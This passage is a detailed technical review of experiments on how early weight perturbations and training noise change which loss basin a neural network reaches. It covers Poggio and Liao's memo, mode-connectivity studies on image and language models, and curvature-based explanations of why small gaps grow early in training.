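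Poggio and Liao also repeated the SGD visualisation with random labels, which the network could only memorise, and found no qualitative difference in the trajectories.

### Branches from a batch gradient descent run

Batch gradient descent has no batch order to vary, so any gap between a branch and the main run must come from the added noise, apart from the effects of rounding. The memo doesn't report a repeat run without added noise, which would have shown whether rounding alone makes two copies of a run diverge on the hardware used.

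Poggio and Liao trained the network from scratch with batch gradient descent and created branches at epochs 0, 10, 50 and 200. Each branch began as a copy of the main run with Gaussian noise added to all layers. They tried noise of 0.25 S, 0.5 S and 1 S, and the plots in the memo are for 0.25 S and 1 S. At every epoch t after the split, they also averaged the weights of the main run and the branch,

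mₜ = ½(θₜ + θₜ′)

and measured the classification error of the averaged network on the whole training set. This traces a third path halfway between the other two. At the moment of branching, the averaged network is simply the main network with half the noise, so it starts out closer to the main run than the branch is. If its error later rises well above the error of both, the two runs have moved to places with higher ground between them.

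A raised error between main run and branch, which the memo calls a "wall", appeared in three cases:

| Branch made at epoch | Noise of 0.25 S | Noise of 1 S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | raised error | raised error |
| 10 | none found | raised error |
| 50 | none found | none found |
| 200 | none found | none found |

In the other cases, the averaged networks had errors close to those of the two runs, and sometimes lower. The branch almost always ended at a slightly different network in the same region, rather than returning to the main run's weights. According to the memo, the earlier the perturbation, the more the final model differs. According to the 2018 version, only early branches reach different basins.

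Each of these epochs is a single update, so the branches start at updates 0, 10, 50 and 200. SGD makes 200 updates in two fifths of an epoch, so by update count even the latest branch starts very early in training. Perturbations of 0.25 S stopped raising the error somewhere in the first ten updates. Later controlled experiments with SGD also found that sensitivity falls steeply near the start of training, but the learning rates and networks differ too much to compare the exact timing.

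The late branches had fewer updates left in which to move away, and the memo has no control for this. Frankle and colleagues did control for it by training every branch for the full length, which made no difference, but they were measuring the effect of batch order and augmentation on other networks.

Noise of 1 S moves the starting point and also substantially lowers the effective learning rate in layers followed by batch normalisation. Making such a layer's weight vector c times longer makes the gradient c times smaller, so each update turns the vector through an angle about c² times smaller. Noise of 1 S makes a layer's weight vector about √2 times longer, so the branch's weight vector initially turns at about half the speed of the main run's. At 0.25 S the slowdown is only about 6%. The higher error of the 1 S branch at epoch 10 could therefore come partly from this lower rate. At epoch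 0 the weights are still random, and adding 1 S of noise to them is close to drawing a new random start.

The memo also doesn't mention recomputing the batch normalisation averages for the averaged networks. If this step was skipped, the error barriers would look higher than they are. The cases with no raised error are more reliable, since poor batch normalisation averages would be unlikely to lower the error.

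Batch gradient descent also never got stuck in a poor local minimum, which surprised the researchers. Its solutions had a test error of about 40%, compared with 32% for SGD. The researchers used these results to support a picture of the loss surface as a collection of basins with flat floors.

### Retraining from three checkpoints

In a further experiment, Poggio and Liao trained the network for 60 epochs of SGD and then 400 epochs of batch gradient descent to get as close as possible to a minimum. They took the networks from SGD epoch 5, SGD epoch 30 and the end of training. They made four copies of each, added noise of 0.1 S to each copy and trained it for another 200 epochs of batch gradient descent. Only the noise differed between the four copies of a network.

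| Network | Updates before the noise | Training error while retraining | Test error while retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD epoch 5 | 2,500 | 18–26% | 32–35% |
| SGD epoch 30 | 15,000 | 0–2% | 31–33% |
| Final | 30,400 | below 0.08% | 31–32.5% |

The error ranges are the limits of the memo's plots, so the curves may span a little less. An error below 0.08% means the model misclassified at most 40 of the 50,000 training images.

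The retraining lasted only 200 updates, and the networks from epoch 5 still misclassified at least 18% of the training images at the end. Comparing them with the retrained final networks therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of stopping early.

In all three cases, the four copies ended at similar but distinct networks, and the paper describes the local surface as much the same at different levels of error. This seems to conflict with its finding that earlier perturbations have larger effects, but the number of updates probably explains the difference. Even the earliest of these three networks had been through 2,500 SGD updates, while the branches with raised error in the batch gradient descent experiment split off within the first ten. The noise was also smaller, at 0.1 S. If the sensitive period is short, all three checkpoints come after it.

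### Do the retrained networks make the same mistakes?

To compare what the networks do, Poggio and Liao took the four retrained copies of each network and added a fifth, which they call a random reference model. For every ordered pair of networks A and B, they computed

P(B correct | A correct) and P(B wrong | A wrong)

that is, how often B is right on the images A gets right, and how often B is wrong on the images A gets wrong. Presumably these are test images, since the converged networks make almost no mistakes on the training set.

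Suppose networks A and B both have a test error of 32%. If they made identical mistakes, the probability that B is wrong where A is wrong and the probability that B is right where A is right would both be 1. If their mistakes were unrelated, these probabilities would be 32% and 68%. If B is wrong on 80% of A's mistakes, A alone is wrong on 0.32 × 0.2 = 6.4% of all images. Because the error rates are equal, B alone is also wrong on 6.4%, so the two networks give different answers on at least 12.8% of the test set. The true disagreement could be higher, because both networks can be wrong and choose different labels. B is right on 1 − 0.064/0.68 ≈ 91% of the images A gets right. When two networks have equal accuracy, either probability determines the other, so the second table adds little.

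The reference network matters because some photographs are hard for almost any network, so even independently trained networks get the same photographs wrong more often than chance predicts. The memo shows the results as coloured grids and concludes that the perturbed copies of all three networks "really become different (although a little similar)" after further training. The grids have no printed values, so it is hard to tell whether the copies from epoch 5 differ more than the copies of the final network, which is the comparison relevant to the timing of the perturbation.

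### Interpolating between retrained copies

Poggio and Liao also mixed two of the four perturbed copies in varying proportions, before and after retraining, for the networks from epoch 30 and the end of training. The mixed networks did about as well as the copies and sometimes had slightly lower errors, which the authors found a little surprising. This advantage disappeared with very large perturbations.

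Before retraining, the average of the two copies has a lower error mostly because averaging cancels some of the noise. The copies are θ + 0.1 S z₁ and θ + 0.1 S z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are independent draws of noise. Their average is θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 S/√2, or about 0.07 S, which puts it closer to θ, where the error was lower. The result after retraining is more informative. By then each copy has taken 200 steps of its own, and the error does not rise between them, which means that they are still in the same basin. This result comes from one pair of copies for each of the two networks.

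### Smaller noise on a converged network

In an appendix, Poggio and Liao repeated the retraining with much smaller noise on a network that had trained for 60 epochs of SGD and 372 of batch gradient descent and reached zero training error. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 times the average magnitude of the weights. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, that is about 0.008 S, roughly a twelfth of the noise in the main retraining experiment. They again made four copies and trained each for 400 epochs of batch gradient descent. No copy misclassified a training image at any point, even immediately after the perturbation, but the four copies ended with different weights.

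The memo presents this as evidence that the minima are flat. A toy loss with two weights shows why. Take L = (x + y − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the line x + y = 1, and start at the solution (0.5, 0.5). Noise moves the point to (0.6, 0.5). The gradient always points along the direction (1, 1), so gradient descent lowers x and y equally and stops at (0.55, 0.45). This removes the part of the noise that raised the loss but keeps the part that moved the point along the line. Two copies with different noise can therefore end at different solutions even if training doesn't amplify the difference between them. The copies in the appendix may differ at the end only because training didn't bring them back together. Checking whether it also amplified their differences would require comparing the gap between them before and after retraining.

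### How much the plots can show

Most of the evidence for "more different" and "slightly different" comes from multidimensional scaling plots, each showing the weights of a single layer. Many show layer 2, which can hold only a small share of the network's weights. A colour image has three channels, so each 3 by 3 filter in that layer has 27 weights, and even 100 filters would have 2,700, or about 1.4% of the total. Poggio and Liao report that other layers look similar, but the two main plots of the batch gradient descent branches show different layers, with layer 2 for noise of 0.25 S and layer 3 for noise of 1 S. The claim that larger noise separates the branches more is plausible, but comparing these plots cannot isolate the effect of noise because the layer also changes.

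The plots also have no common scale. Each is scaled to fit its own points, so four runs that end very close together can fill the frame just as four distant runs would. The memo relies on such a plot when it describes the four copies of the converged network as significantly different.

Smooth, orderly paths on a plot are also weak evidence that the loss surface is itself smooth or orderly. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied principal component analysis, which projects points onto the few directions in which they spread the most. They proved that a long random walk in many dimensions has most of its spread in the first few of these directions, and that its projection is a smooth looping curve, although each step is random. The training path of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a distribution of spread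 much like that of a random walk with drift. Classical multidimensional scaling gives the same picture as principal component analysis when it uses ordinary straight-line distances. The proof doesn't exactly cover the memo's cosine-based plots, but they looked much like the straight-line versions. The errors of the averaged networks avoid all these problems because they come from running the whole network on the training set.

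The experiments also have few repeats. They use one small architecture and one dataset, and all the checkpoints for the retraining experiments come from a single run. For batch gradient descent, the memo shows one main run and one branch for each combination of epoch and noise. At epoch 10, noise of 1 S led to higher error and noise of 0.25 S did not, but this comparison is based on only two branches, and another draw of the noise could have changed either result.

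## How the effect depends on the timing and size of the perturbation

Poggio and Liao's results suggested that earlier perturbations matter more, but they ran only one branch for each combination of epoch and noise. In 2020, two papers measured the effect of timing on several networks. Their experiments gave each copy fresh training noise instead of perturbing the weights once, so the results show how late in training ordinary noise can still change the basin where a run ends. In 2025, experiments also varied the size of a single perturbation.

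### Fresh training noise

Frankle and colleagues tested five image classifiers. They trained LeNet, the smallest, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained ResNet-20 and VGG-16 (a plain convolutional network with 14.7 million weights) on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet. They counted a network as stable if its error rose by less than 2 percentage points, which matches the rises that other researchers had found along curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks.

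At initialisation, only LeNet was stable, with a rise of less than one point. For the other four, networks partway along the line did no better than random guessing, even on the training images. The number of weights doesn't explain the difference, because LeNet has 266,000 and ResNet-20 has 274,000. LeNet had an easier task, a different optimiser and smaller batches, any of which might explain it.

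In all the other networks, the rise in error shrank as the researchers made the copies later in training. ResNet-20 became stable after 2,000 of its 63,000 updates (3% of training) and VGG-16 after 1,000 updates (1.5%). The ImageNet networks became stable much later, ResNet-50 at epoch 18 of 90 (20%) and Inception-v3 at epoch 28 (16%). The difference is even larger when measured in images. ResNet-20 had processed 256,000 images (2,000 updates × 128 images) when it became stable, and ResNet-50 had processed about 23 million (18 epochs × 1.28 million images).

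These times are for test error. On training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point the researchers tested. For the networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the training and test results agreed.

Copies made late in training have less time to move apart, but the results did not change when Frankle and colleagues controlled for this on ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Lack of time is also unlikely to explain the ResNet-50 results, since copies made at epoch 18 still had 72 epochs of training left.

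Pruning a network, which means removing some of its weights, also changes when it becomes stable. Frankle and colleagues trained a network to the end, deleted its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at an earlier update k, and trained this sparse network again with different training noise. Sparse ResNet-50s became stable when k was at epoch 5, compared with epoch 18 for the full network, and sparse Inception-v3s at epoch 6, compared with epoch 28. When the researchers deleted weights at random instead, the sparse networks were unstable at every k they tried, except for LeNet. At these extreme levels of pruning, sparse networks matched the full network's accuracy only if they were stable.

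Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the same year, in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They trained ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On both datasets, the error barrier between two copies of a run was close to zero if they separated from the original run after two to five epochs. The paper's summary gives a narrower range of two to three epochs.

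The standard schedule lowers the learning rate in steps, so children split off late spend more of their training making small updates and could stay close together for that reason alone. Fort and colleagues controlled for this by repeating the experiment with a constant learning rate and training the children for as many epochs as the parent. The barrier still disappeared within a few epochs, although the children's predictions kept growing more alike with later splits.

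*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) reproduced the splitting experiment with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The loss barrier again fell quickly as the split moved later. The curvature along the line between the trained copies also rose in the middle, and this rise persisted for later splits than the loss barrier did. The split time at which two copies count as "connected" therefore depends partly on whether researchers measure loss or curvature.

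### One perturbation at different times and sizes

Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights only once, so they could choose both the size and the timing of the perturbation. Their standard network was a ResNet-20 with about a million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The learning rate rose to its peak of 0.1 over the first 500 of the 25,000 updates (2%), then fell steadily.

At initialisation, even the smallest perturbation tested led to a large barrier at the end of training. The experiments first perturbed all the weights at 0.01% of the initialisation scale (σ = 0.0001), using the gradient of a random batch as the direction, then kept σ the same and perturbed a smaller and smaller share of the weights. Changing one weight in a million was enough to produce a barrier. This change is well below the noise from hardware rounding, so on a machine that does not add numbers in a fixed order, rounding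 alone could determine which basin the model ends up in.

The same perturbations had much less effect when the researchers applied them at update 125, 0.5% of the way through training. The learning rate had by then reached only about a quarter of its peak. The copies made at that point still had 99.5% of their training left, so lack of time cannot explain the drop. According to the paper's conference poster, sensitivity to small perturbations falls within the first 2% of training, which is the warm-up period.

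Stability continued to increase long after that. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initialisation scale left a barrier. By a rough calculation, the threshold had risen about a million-fold, from 0.0000001 to 0.1 of the length of the initial weight vector. The starting figure is for noise at σ = 0.0001 applied to one weight in a million, which makes the change 1,000 times shorter than applying the same noise to every weight. The true increase may be larger, since that change was enough at initialisation and a smaller one might have been too.

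Part of the late stability may come from the learning-rate schedule. When the learning rate falls steadily to zero, the learning rates in the second half of training add up to only about a quarter of the total, so a branch made at the halfway point can move less than one made at the start. A constant learning rate, like the one Fort and colleagues used, would separate the effect of the schedule from the effect of the perturbation's timing.

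The high barriers that Kwok and colleagues measured do not come from badly trained networks. All the networks ended with test accuracies of 88–90%, and the barrier heights did not follow the final accuracy or training loss. The choice of layers to perturb also made little difference. Perturbing only the biases and normalisation weights gave similar trends, apart from some larger barriers for the smallest perturbations at initialisation, which the researchers attribute to numerical error.

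An experiment that measured the spread of outcomes instead of barriers also suggests that size hardly matters at the very start. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) reports the test accuracy of 100 training runs of 30 epochs for each of several perturbation sizes ε. Each perturbation added a random number between −ε and ε to every weight of a reference network. The variation in accuracy did not depend on ε. This is weaker evidence than a barrier measurement, because two networks can differ in accuracy within one basin or have the same accuracy in different basins.

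Together, the results suggest that the effect of a perturbation's size depends on when it is applied. Near initialisation, every size that researchers have tested is large enough to change the basin, so a larger perturbation has little additional effect. Later, a perturbation must exceed a threshold to change the basin, and that threshold rises as training continues. The point at which a network becomes stable therefore depends on the size of the perturbation.

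### Random directions and gradient directions

Kwok and colleagues compared Gaussian noise with batch noise, which is roughly an extra training step on a random batch. Both produced high barriers when applied at initialisation. The researchers conclude that early instability depends mainly on the state of the network and little on the direction or size of the perturbation.

Later in training, the direction of the perturbation does matter. Networks were more stable to Gaussian noise than to batch noise of the same length, which fits the fact that very little of a random vector lies along any one steep direction of the loss surface. In a network with a million weights, Gaussian noise with 10% of the length of the initial weight vector moves the weights by only about 0.01% of that length along such a direction.

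The choice of noise therefore affects the measured time of stabilisation, at least for perturbations large enough to matter late in training. Kwok and colleagues warn that findings based on training noise may not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Conversely, a network that Gaussian noise no longer moves out of its basin may still be sensitive to an unusual batch of data.

### An inflection point in VGG-16 and ResNet-20

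Zhou and colleagues also used a single perturbation and identical training noise. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and cutting it tenfold at epochs 80 and 120. They varied when they applied the perturbation and when they made the comparison, but kept the perturbation's size fixed.

They write that size as ‖ε‖₀ = 10⁻⁷, but ‖ε‖₀ conventionally means the number of nonzero entries in ε, which must be a whole number. If they meant the length of the whole vector, spreading it evenly over VGG-16's 14.7 million weights would change each weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. A typical starting weight in one of its large layers is around 0.02, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would erase almost all of the perturbation. They more plausibly meant a change of up to 10⁻⁷ in each weight, because that would survive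 rounding. It would still be far smaller than the noise of a normal SGD update.

For VGG-16, a substantial loss barrier appeared only if the perturbation came at or before update 2,500 and the copies were compared after that update. Disagreement between the copies showed a similar pattern. The cosine dissimilarity of their weights peaked at update 2,500 regardless of when the perturbation occurred. Zhou and colleagues call this update the inflection point and conjecture that it marks the change from a chaotic phase of training to a stable one. For ResNet-20, they place it between updates 100 and 500, about when a separate measure of how fast the network's function changes also settled.

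In the VGG-16 result, the lack of a barrier after late perturbations is better evidence of stability than the lack of a barrier in comparisons made before update 2,500. The early result may partly reflect how little the networks had learned at that point, whereas by the time of the late perturbations they had learned enough for a barrier to show. However, the late result covers only one very small perturbation, and Kwok and colleagues' results suggest that a larger one would still have had an effect after the inflection point.

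### Why the times differ

The table collects the results for networks that started from random weights.

| Study | Network and data | Difference between the copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | LeNet, MNIST | Fresh training noise | Stable from the start |
| Frankle and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Fresh training noise | Stable from update 2,000 (3%) |
| Frankle and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Fresh training noise | Stable from update 1,000 (1.5%) |
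| Frankle and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Fresh training noise | Stable from epoch 18 (20%) |
| Frankle and colleagues | Inception-v3, ImageNet | Fresh training noise | Stable from epoch 28 (16%) |
| Fort and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Fresh training noise | Barrier near zero from epoch 2–5 |
| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation, 0.01% of initialisation scale | Barrier much lower by update 125 (0.5%) |
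| Kwok and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation, 10% of initialisation scale | Barrier remains after update 12,500 (50%) |
| Zhou and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation, 10⁻⁷ | Inflection near update 2,500 |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | One perturbation, 10⁻⁷ | Inflection at updates 100–500 |

The ResNet-20 results on CIFAR-10 are the easiest to compare. A tiny perturbation loses most of its effect within the first few hundred updates, while fresh training noise matters for one or two thousand. The two to three epochs in Fort and colleagues' experiment would be about 800 to 1,200 updates with batches of 128 images. One would expect fresh noise to matter for longer because it is larger than these perturbations and keeps acting after the run is copied, so it can still push a run into a different basin when a tiny change no longer can.

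VGG-16 does not fit this explanation. Zhou and colleagues found that a tiny perturbation mattered until about update 2,500, whereas Frankle and colleagues found the network stable to fresh noise from update 1,000. The two studies also differ on which network settles first. The difference in measures may be one reason. Frankle and colleagues used classification error and allowed a rise of 2 points, while Zhou and colleagues used test loss, which can rise when the blended network is less confident, even if it gives the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also compared the copies at many points during training, which could matter because a barrier between two half-trained networks may disappear by the end. Differences in the details of the networks or training could also contribute. Running both designs on the same VGG-16 would test these explanations.

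The barrier declines gradually as the copy is made later in training, so a cutoff stricter than 2 points would give a later stabilisation time. Percentages of training can also mislead when comparing studies of different lengths. Kwok and colleagues trained for 25,000 updates and Frankle and colleagues for 63,000, so 2% of training is 500 updates in the first study and 1,260 in the second.

### Language models in 2026

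The pattern is less simple in experiments on language models during pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 76.8 million weights for 5,000 updates and made a perturbed copy of each of ten checkpoints. They trained each checkpoint and its copy for another 200 updates on identical batches, and measured the relative distance between the two models' next updates. Changing the weights by one part in 100,000 at update 2,000 led to a distance of 0.960, so the two models were taking almost unrelated steps. The same change at update 4,000 led to a distance of 0.039.

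In three independent training runs, the checkpoints with the highest sensitivity scores were at updates 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500, or 30–70% of the way through training. The checkpoints with the lowest scores were at updates 4,000 or 5,000. Late perturbations had less effect in all three runs, but the effect did not decline steadily from the start. Its size also varied, with a distance of only 0.236 at the sensitive checkpoint of the third run.

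Much of this pattern follows the learning rate, which had a correlation of 0.984 with the distance between updates across the ten checkpoints. When the learning rate changes over training, an experiment on timing also compares different learning rates. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a design that avoids this problem by starting all branches after the warm-up and before the final decay, while the learning rate is constant. Each branch then processes the remaining data in a new order.

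Liu and colleagues found that making a perturbation to the weights a hundred times larger, from one part in a million to one part in 10,000, barely changed the distance between the two runs' weights after 200 updates. When they instead perturbed the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, the same increase in size raised the relative distance between the weights from 0.113 to 0.818. A small perturbation to the weights may therefore already have reached its full effect, while a small perturbation to the running average has not.

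Timing made no visible difference to the distance between the two copies' updates when one copy received a different stream of data. In a larger model with 1.485 billion weights, that distance was about 1.39 at every checkpoint, close to the 1.41 expected of unrelated steps. Two copies that process different batches take different steps however stable the model is, so we can't tell from this distance whether they remain in the same basin.

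*Learned, Then Lost* (2026) measures barriers in a pretraining experiment, but it changes the training data instead of the weights. One of its changes, made with random characters, deliberately perturbed the gradient 10% more than the others and in a different direction, yet it produced barriers indistinguishable from theirs. That agrees with the weak effect of size early in image training, although a 10% difference is small compared with the millionfold range of sizes that Kwok and colleagues tested.

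Liu and colleagues followed their copies for at most 2,000 updates and did not measure loss barriers. Their results therefore show when a language model's next few hundred steps are sensitive to a small change, but its final basin may be sensitive at different times.

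## Why small differences grow early in training and fade later

Changing one weight in a million at the very start of training can make a ResNet-20 end up in a different basin, while a much larger change halfway through often can't. The update rule and the curvature of the loss surface partly explain this difference.

### What one update does to a small gap

Take two copies of a network whose weights differ by a tiny vector δ. Each copy follows its own gradient, so after one update the gap between them is

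δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − η [∇L(θₜ + δₜ) − ∇L(θₜ)]

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the gradient changes from place to place. For a small gap, the difference between the two gradients is close to Hδₜ, which gives

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηH) δₜ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Kwok and colleagues derive the same formula in an appendix. The Hessian has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, and along each of them the loss bends by a single amount λ, the eigenvalue or curvature. One update multiplies the part of the gap along such a direction by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1:

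| Curvature λ | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.1 | grows by 10% per update |
| 0 | 1 | stays the same |
| 2 | 0.8 | shrinks by 20% per update |
| 10 | 0 | disappears in one update |
| 19 | −0.9 | shrinks, and flips direction each time |
| 21 | −1.1 | grows, and flips direction each time |

The gap between the original and perturbed weights grows where the curvature is negative or above 2/η (20 in this case), where η is the learning rate, and shrinks in between. Negative curvature pushes the two sets of weights apart, like two nearby balls rolling off a ridge in opposite directions. When the curvature is above 2/η, each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, which also widens the gap.

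At a curvature of −1, SGD without momentum widens a gap by 10% per update. A gap of 0.000001 therefore reaches order one after ln(1,000,000)/ln(1.1) ≈ 145 updates, less than a third of a CIFAR-10 epoch with batches of 100. Image classifiers usually train with momentum, which carries over a share of each step into the next. With a share of 0.9, the gap grows by a factor of about 1.32 per update and reaches order one after about 50 updates. Momentum also raises the upper curvature threshold from 20 to 38.

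Over many updates the matrices I − ηH multiply together, and H changes along the way. If all the curvatures stayed between 0 and 2/η at every update, a small gap could never grow. If some fall outside that range, the gap may grow, depending on how much of it lies along the directions with those curvatures and how long those directions keep them. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the gap, not its actual size. With SGD, H is the Hessian of the current batch's loss. Its highest and lowest curvatures are on average at least as extreme as those of the full training loss, so batches can amplify a gap even where the full loss would not.

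The formula holds only while the gap is small. Once the copies are far apart they meet different curvatures, and exponential growth stops.

### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has one input, one hidden neuron without a threshold function, and one output. The network computes w₁w₂x, and its only training example asks for an output of 1 when x is 1. The loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

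and one update of gradient descent changes the weights to

w₁′ = w₁ + η(1 − w₁w₂)w₂
w₂′ = w₂ + η(1 − w₁w₂)w₁

Adding and subtracting the two lines shows that each update multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + η(1 − w₁w₂) and the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − η(1 − w₁w₂). With η = 0.1 and small weights, the sum grows by about 10% per update and the difference shrinks by about 10%. Training from (0.01, 0.01) therefore increases both weights together. They pass 0.7 after about 48 updates and settle at (1, 1), where the loss is zero.

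Subtracting 0.03 from w₁ at the start gives (−0.02, 0.01) and changes the sum from 0.02 to −0.01. The sum's multiplier stays positive throughout, so the sum stays negative, and it keeps decreasing until the weights settle at (−1, −1).

The same change at (0.7, 0.7) gives (0.67, 0.70). The sum is still far above zero, and training ends at about (0.990, 1.010). The gap between the two runs shrinks from 0.03 to about 0.014.

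The line w₁ + w₂ = 0 is the ridge between the two basins. Subtracting more than 0.02 from one weight moves a run at (0.01, 0.01) across the ridge, but a run at (0.7, 0.7) needs a subtraction of more than 1.4, 70 times as much. The size of perturbation needed to change the outcome also rose during Kwok and colleagues' ResNet-20 training, though by a much larger factor.

The curvatures along the unperturbed path show why the gap first grows and then fades:

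| Weights | Curvature along (1, 1) | Multiplier | Curvature along (1, −1) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | −1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| (0.3, 0.3) | −0.73 | 1.07 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 1 |

The curvature along (1, 1) turns positive when the weights reach 0.58, about 45 updates into the run. At the minimum it is 2, while the curvature along (1, −1) is zero. Training therefore undoes only the part of a late perturbation that lies along (1, 1), as on the toy loss whose solutions form the line x + y = 1. If 0.03 is subtracted from w₁ at (1, 1), further training moves the weights to about (0.985, 1.015).

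The solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function, since the weights multiply to 1 in both. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero and the loss is 0.5, which makes the loss barrier 0.5. A curved path can't avoid this barrier, because at least one weight must pass through zero on the way from positive to negative, and the loss there is also 0.5.

In the example, a perturbation of 0.01 at the start would not have changed the outcome, but in the ResNet-20 even the smallest perturbation tested at initialisation did. This may be because a network with a million weights has very many such ridges, so a random starting point is likely to be close to at least one.

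### Where negative curvature comes from

For a squared error on one example with target y, the Hessian has two parts:

H = J Jᵀ + (f − y) ∇²f

Here f is the network's output, J is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives. J Jᵀ can't produce negative curvature, because along any direction u it contributes (J·u)², which is never negative. All the negative curvature comes from the other term, the error times ∇²f, which measures how the output curves as the weights change. In the two-weight network, J is almost zero at the start and the error is −1, so this term dominates. At the minimum the error is zero and only J Jᵀ remains. Cross-entropy loss splits in the same way. If a model's output is linear in its weights, ∇²f is zero, so the loss has no negative curvature.

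As the training error falls, then, a network should lose its negative curvature and the gaps between runs should stop growing. But this can't fully explain the ResNet-20's behaviour, because its sensitivity to the smallest perturbations had already dropped by update 125, a third of an epoch into training, when a classifier still gets many images wrong.

Measurements of curvature also cast doubt on the simple explanation. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tracked the ratio of the lowest to the highest curvature throughout training in several networks, including a ResNet. The lowest was almost always negative, but small compared with the highest. The ratio didn't change noticeably at the point after which separately trained copies ended up linearly connected. The loss was also nearly always convex along the line between pairs of updates,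 typically well before that point. Yunis notes that he may have sampled too sparsely to catch a change.

Even slightly negative curvature can move two copies of a model far apart if it lasts. Suppose the highest curvature is 20 and the lowest is −0.2, which is 1% of that size. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between the copies in the lowest-curvature direction grows by 2% per update, and goes from 0.000001 to about 1 in roughly 700 updates. Gaps could therefore keep growing late in training. This fits the behaviour of copies that branch late, whose weights can end up far apart with no loss barrier between them. The curvature at a point determines whether two copies move apart, but whether they end in different basins depends on the loss surface further away.

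### Does the gap grow exponentially?

If the linear account held throughout training, the distance between two copies would follow an exponential curve, and so would the barrier. For two nearby copies a distance s apart, with curvature λ along the line between them, the loss at the midpoint minus the average loss at the endpoints is −λs²/8. Under negative curvature, the barrier would therefore grow at twice the exponential rate of the distance.

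Kwok and colleagues tracked both quantities while training their standard ResNet-20, and neither grew exponentially. They do not identify the mechanism that sets the rates they observed. The curves for different perturbation sizes were so similar that the team averaged them into one. During exponential growth, a perturbation a thousand times larger should leave the copies a thousand times further apart, so the overlap suggests that any exponential phase was already over, or that there never was one. The size of a weight perturbation also hardly mattered in Liu and colleagues' language model, which supports the same interpretation.

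An exponential phase lasting 100 updates would be easy to miss, because it would take up only 0.4% of a 25,000-update run, and measurements every few hundred updates would show only the plateau after it. Warm-up also makes the growth harder to interpret. While the learning rate is climbing, even a constant curvature of −1 makes the gap grow slowly at first and then faster and faster. At that curvature and without momentum, a gap of 0.000001 would take about 375 updates to reach order one in Kwok and colleagues' standard run, compared with 145 at the full learning rate. Measuring the gap at every update of the first epoch would show whether there is a short exponential phase.

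### Measuring the rate of separation

Researchers who study training as a dynamical system have made similar measurements on much smaller networks. They estimate a Lyapunov exponent Λ, the average rate at which two nearby runs separate, with the gap after t updates growing like e^(Λt). A positive Λ means the runs separate exponentially, the usual sign of chaos, and a negative Λ means they converge.

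In *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) trained a network with 83 weights to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements. They used batch gradient descent on 120 flowers and shifted every starting weight by a random amount of up to 0.00000001.

With a learning rate of 0.01, the researchers found no exponential separation. The gap rose and fell irregularly, with a slow upward trend, and the pattern depended on the starting weights. Results were similar for shifts from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻². The researchers first suspected that the weights were wandering at random along flat directions of the loss surface, but they found no weights that covered a long distance and ended up near where they began, as wandering weights would. They think it more likely that cross-entropy loss keeps driving the weights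 away from zero, because the loss keeps falling as the correct label's score rises, even after the model predicts that label, and that the copies drift apart as they move outward.

When they perturbed the network after 4,000 updates, the gap usually either stayed flat or dropped quickly and then declined very slowly, though it occasionally rose. They suggest that a few directions have multipliers below 1 and many have multipliers of exactly 1, as the two-weight network does near its minimum.

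With a learning rate of 1, the gap grew exponentially at first. The average exponent across 500 random starts was about 0.33, or 39% growth per update. This average excludes the roughly 10% of starts whose curves fit an exponential poorly or whose exponent was below 0.05, so it slightly overstates the typical rate. With a learning rate of 5, the network learned almost nothing, and its loss alternated between regular cycles and irregular bursts.

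In *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2025), the same group found faster separation in a larger network, which had 50,890 weights and was trained on all 60,000 MNIST training digits, again with batch gradient descent. With a learning rate of 10, the gap nearly doubled with every update (the exponent was about 0.68) for about 30 updates, growing by a factor of several hundred million, and then levelled off. Exponential separation began to appear at learning rates between 1 and 10. Training was fastest, measured by the updates needed to reach 90% test accuracy, at a learning rate of about 7.5, roughly where almost every random start began to show exponential separation.

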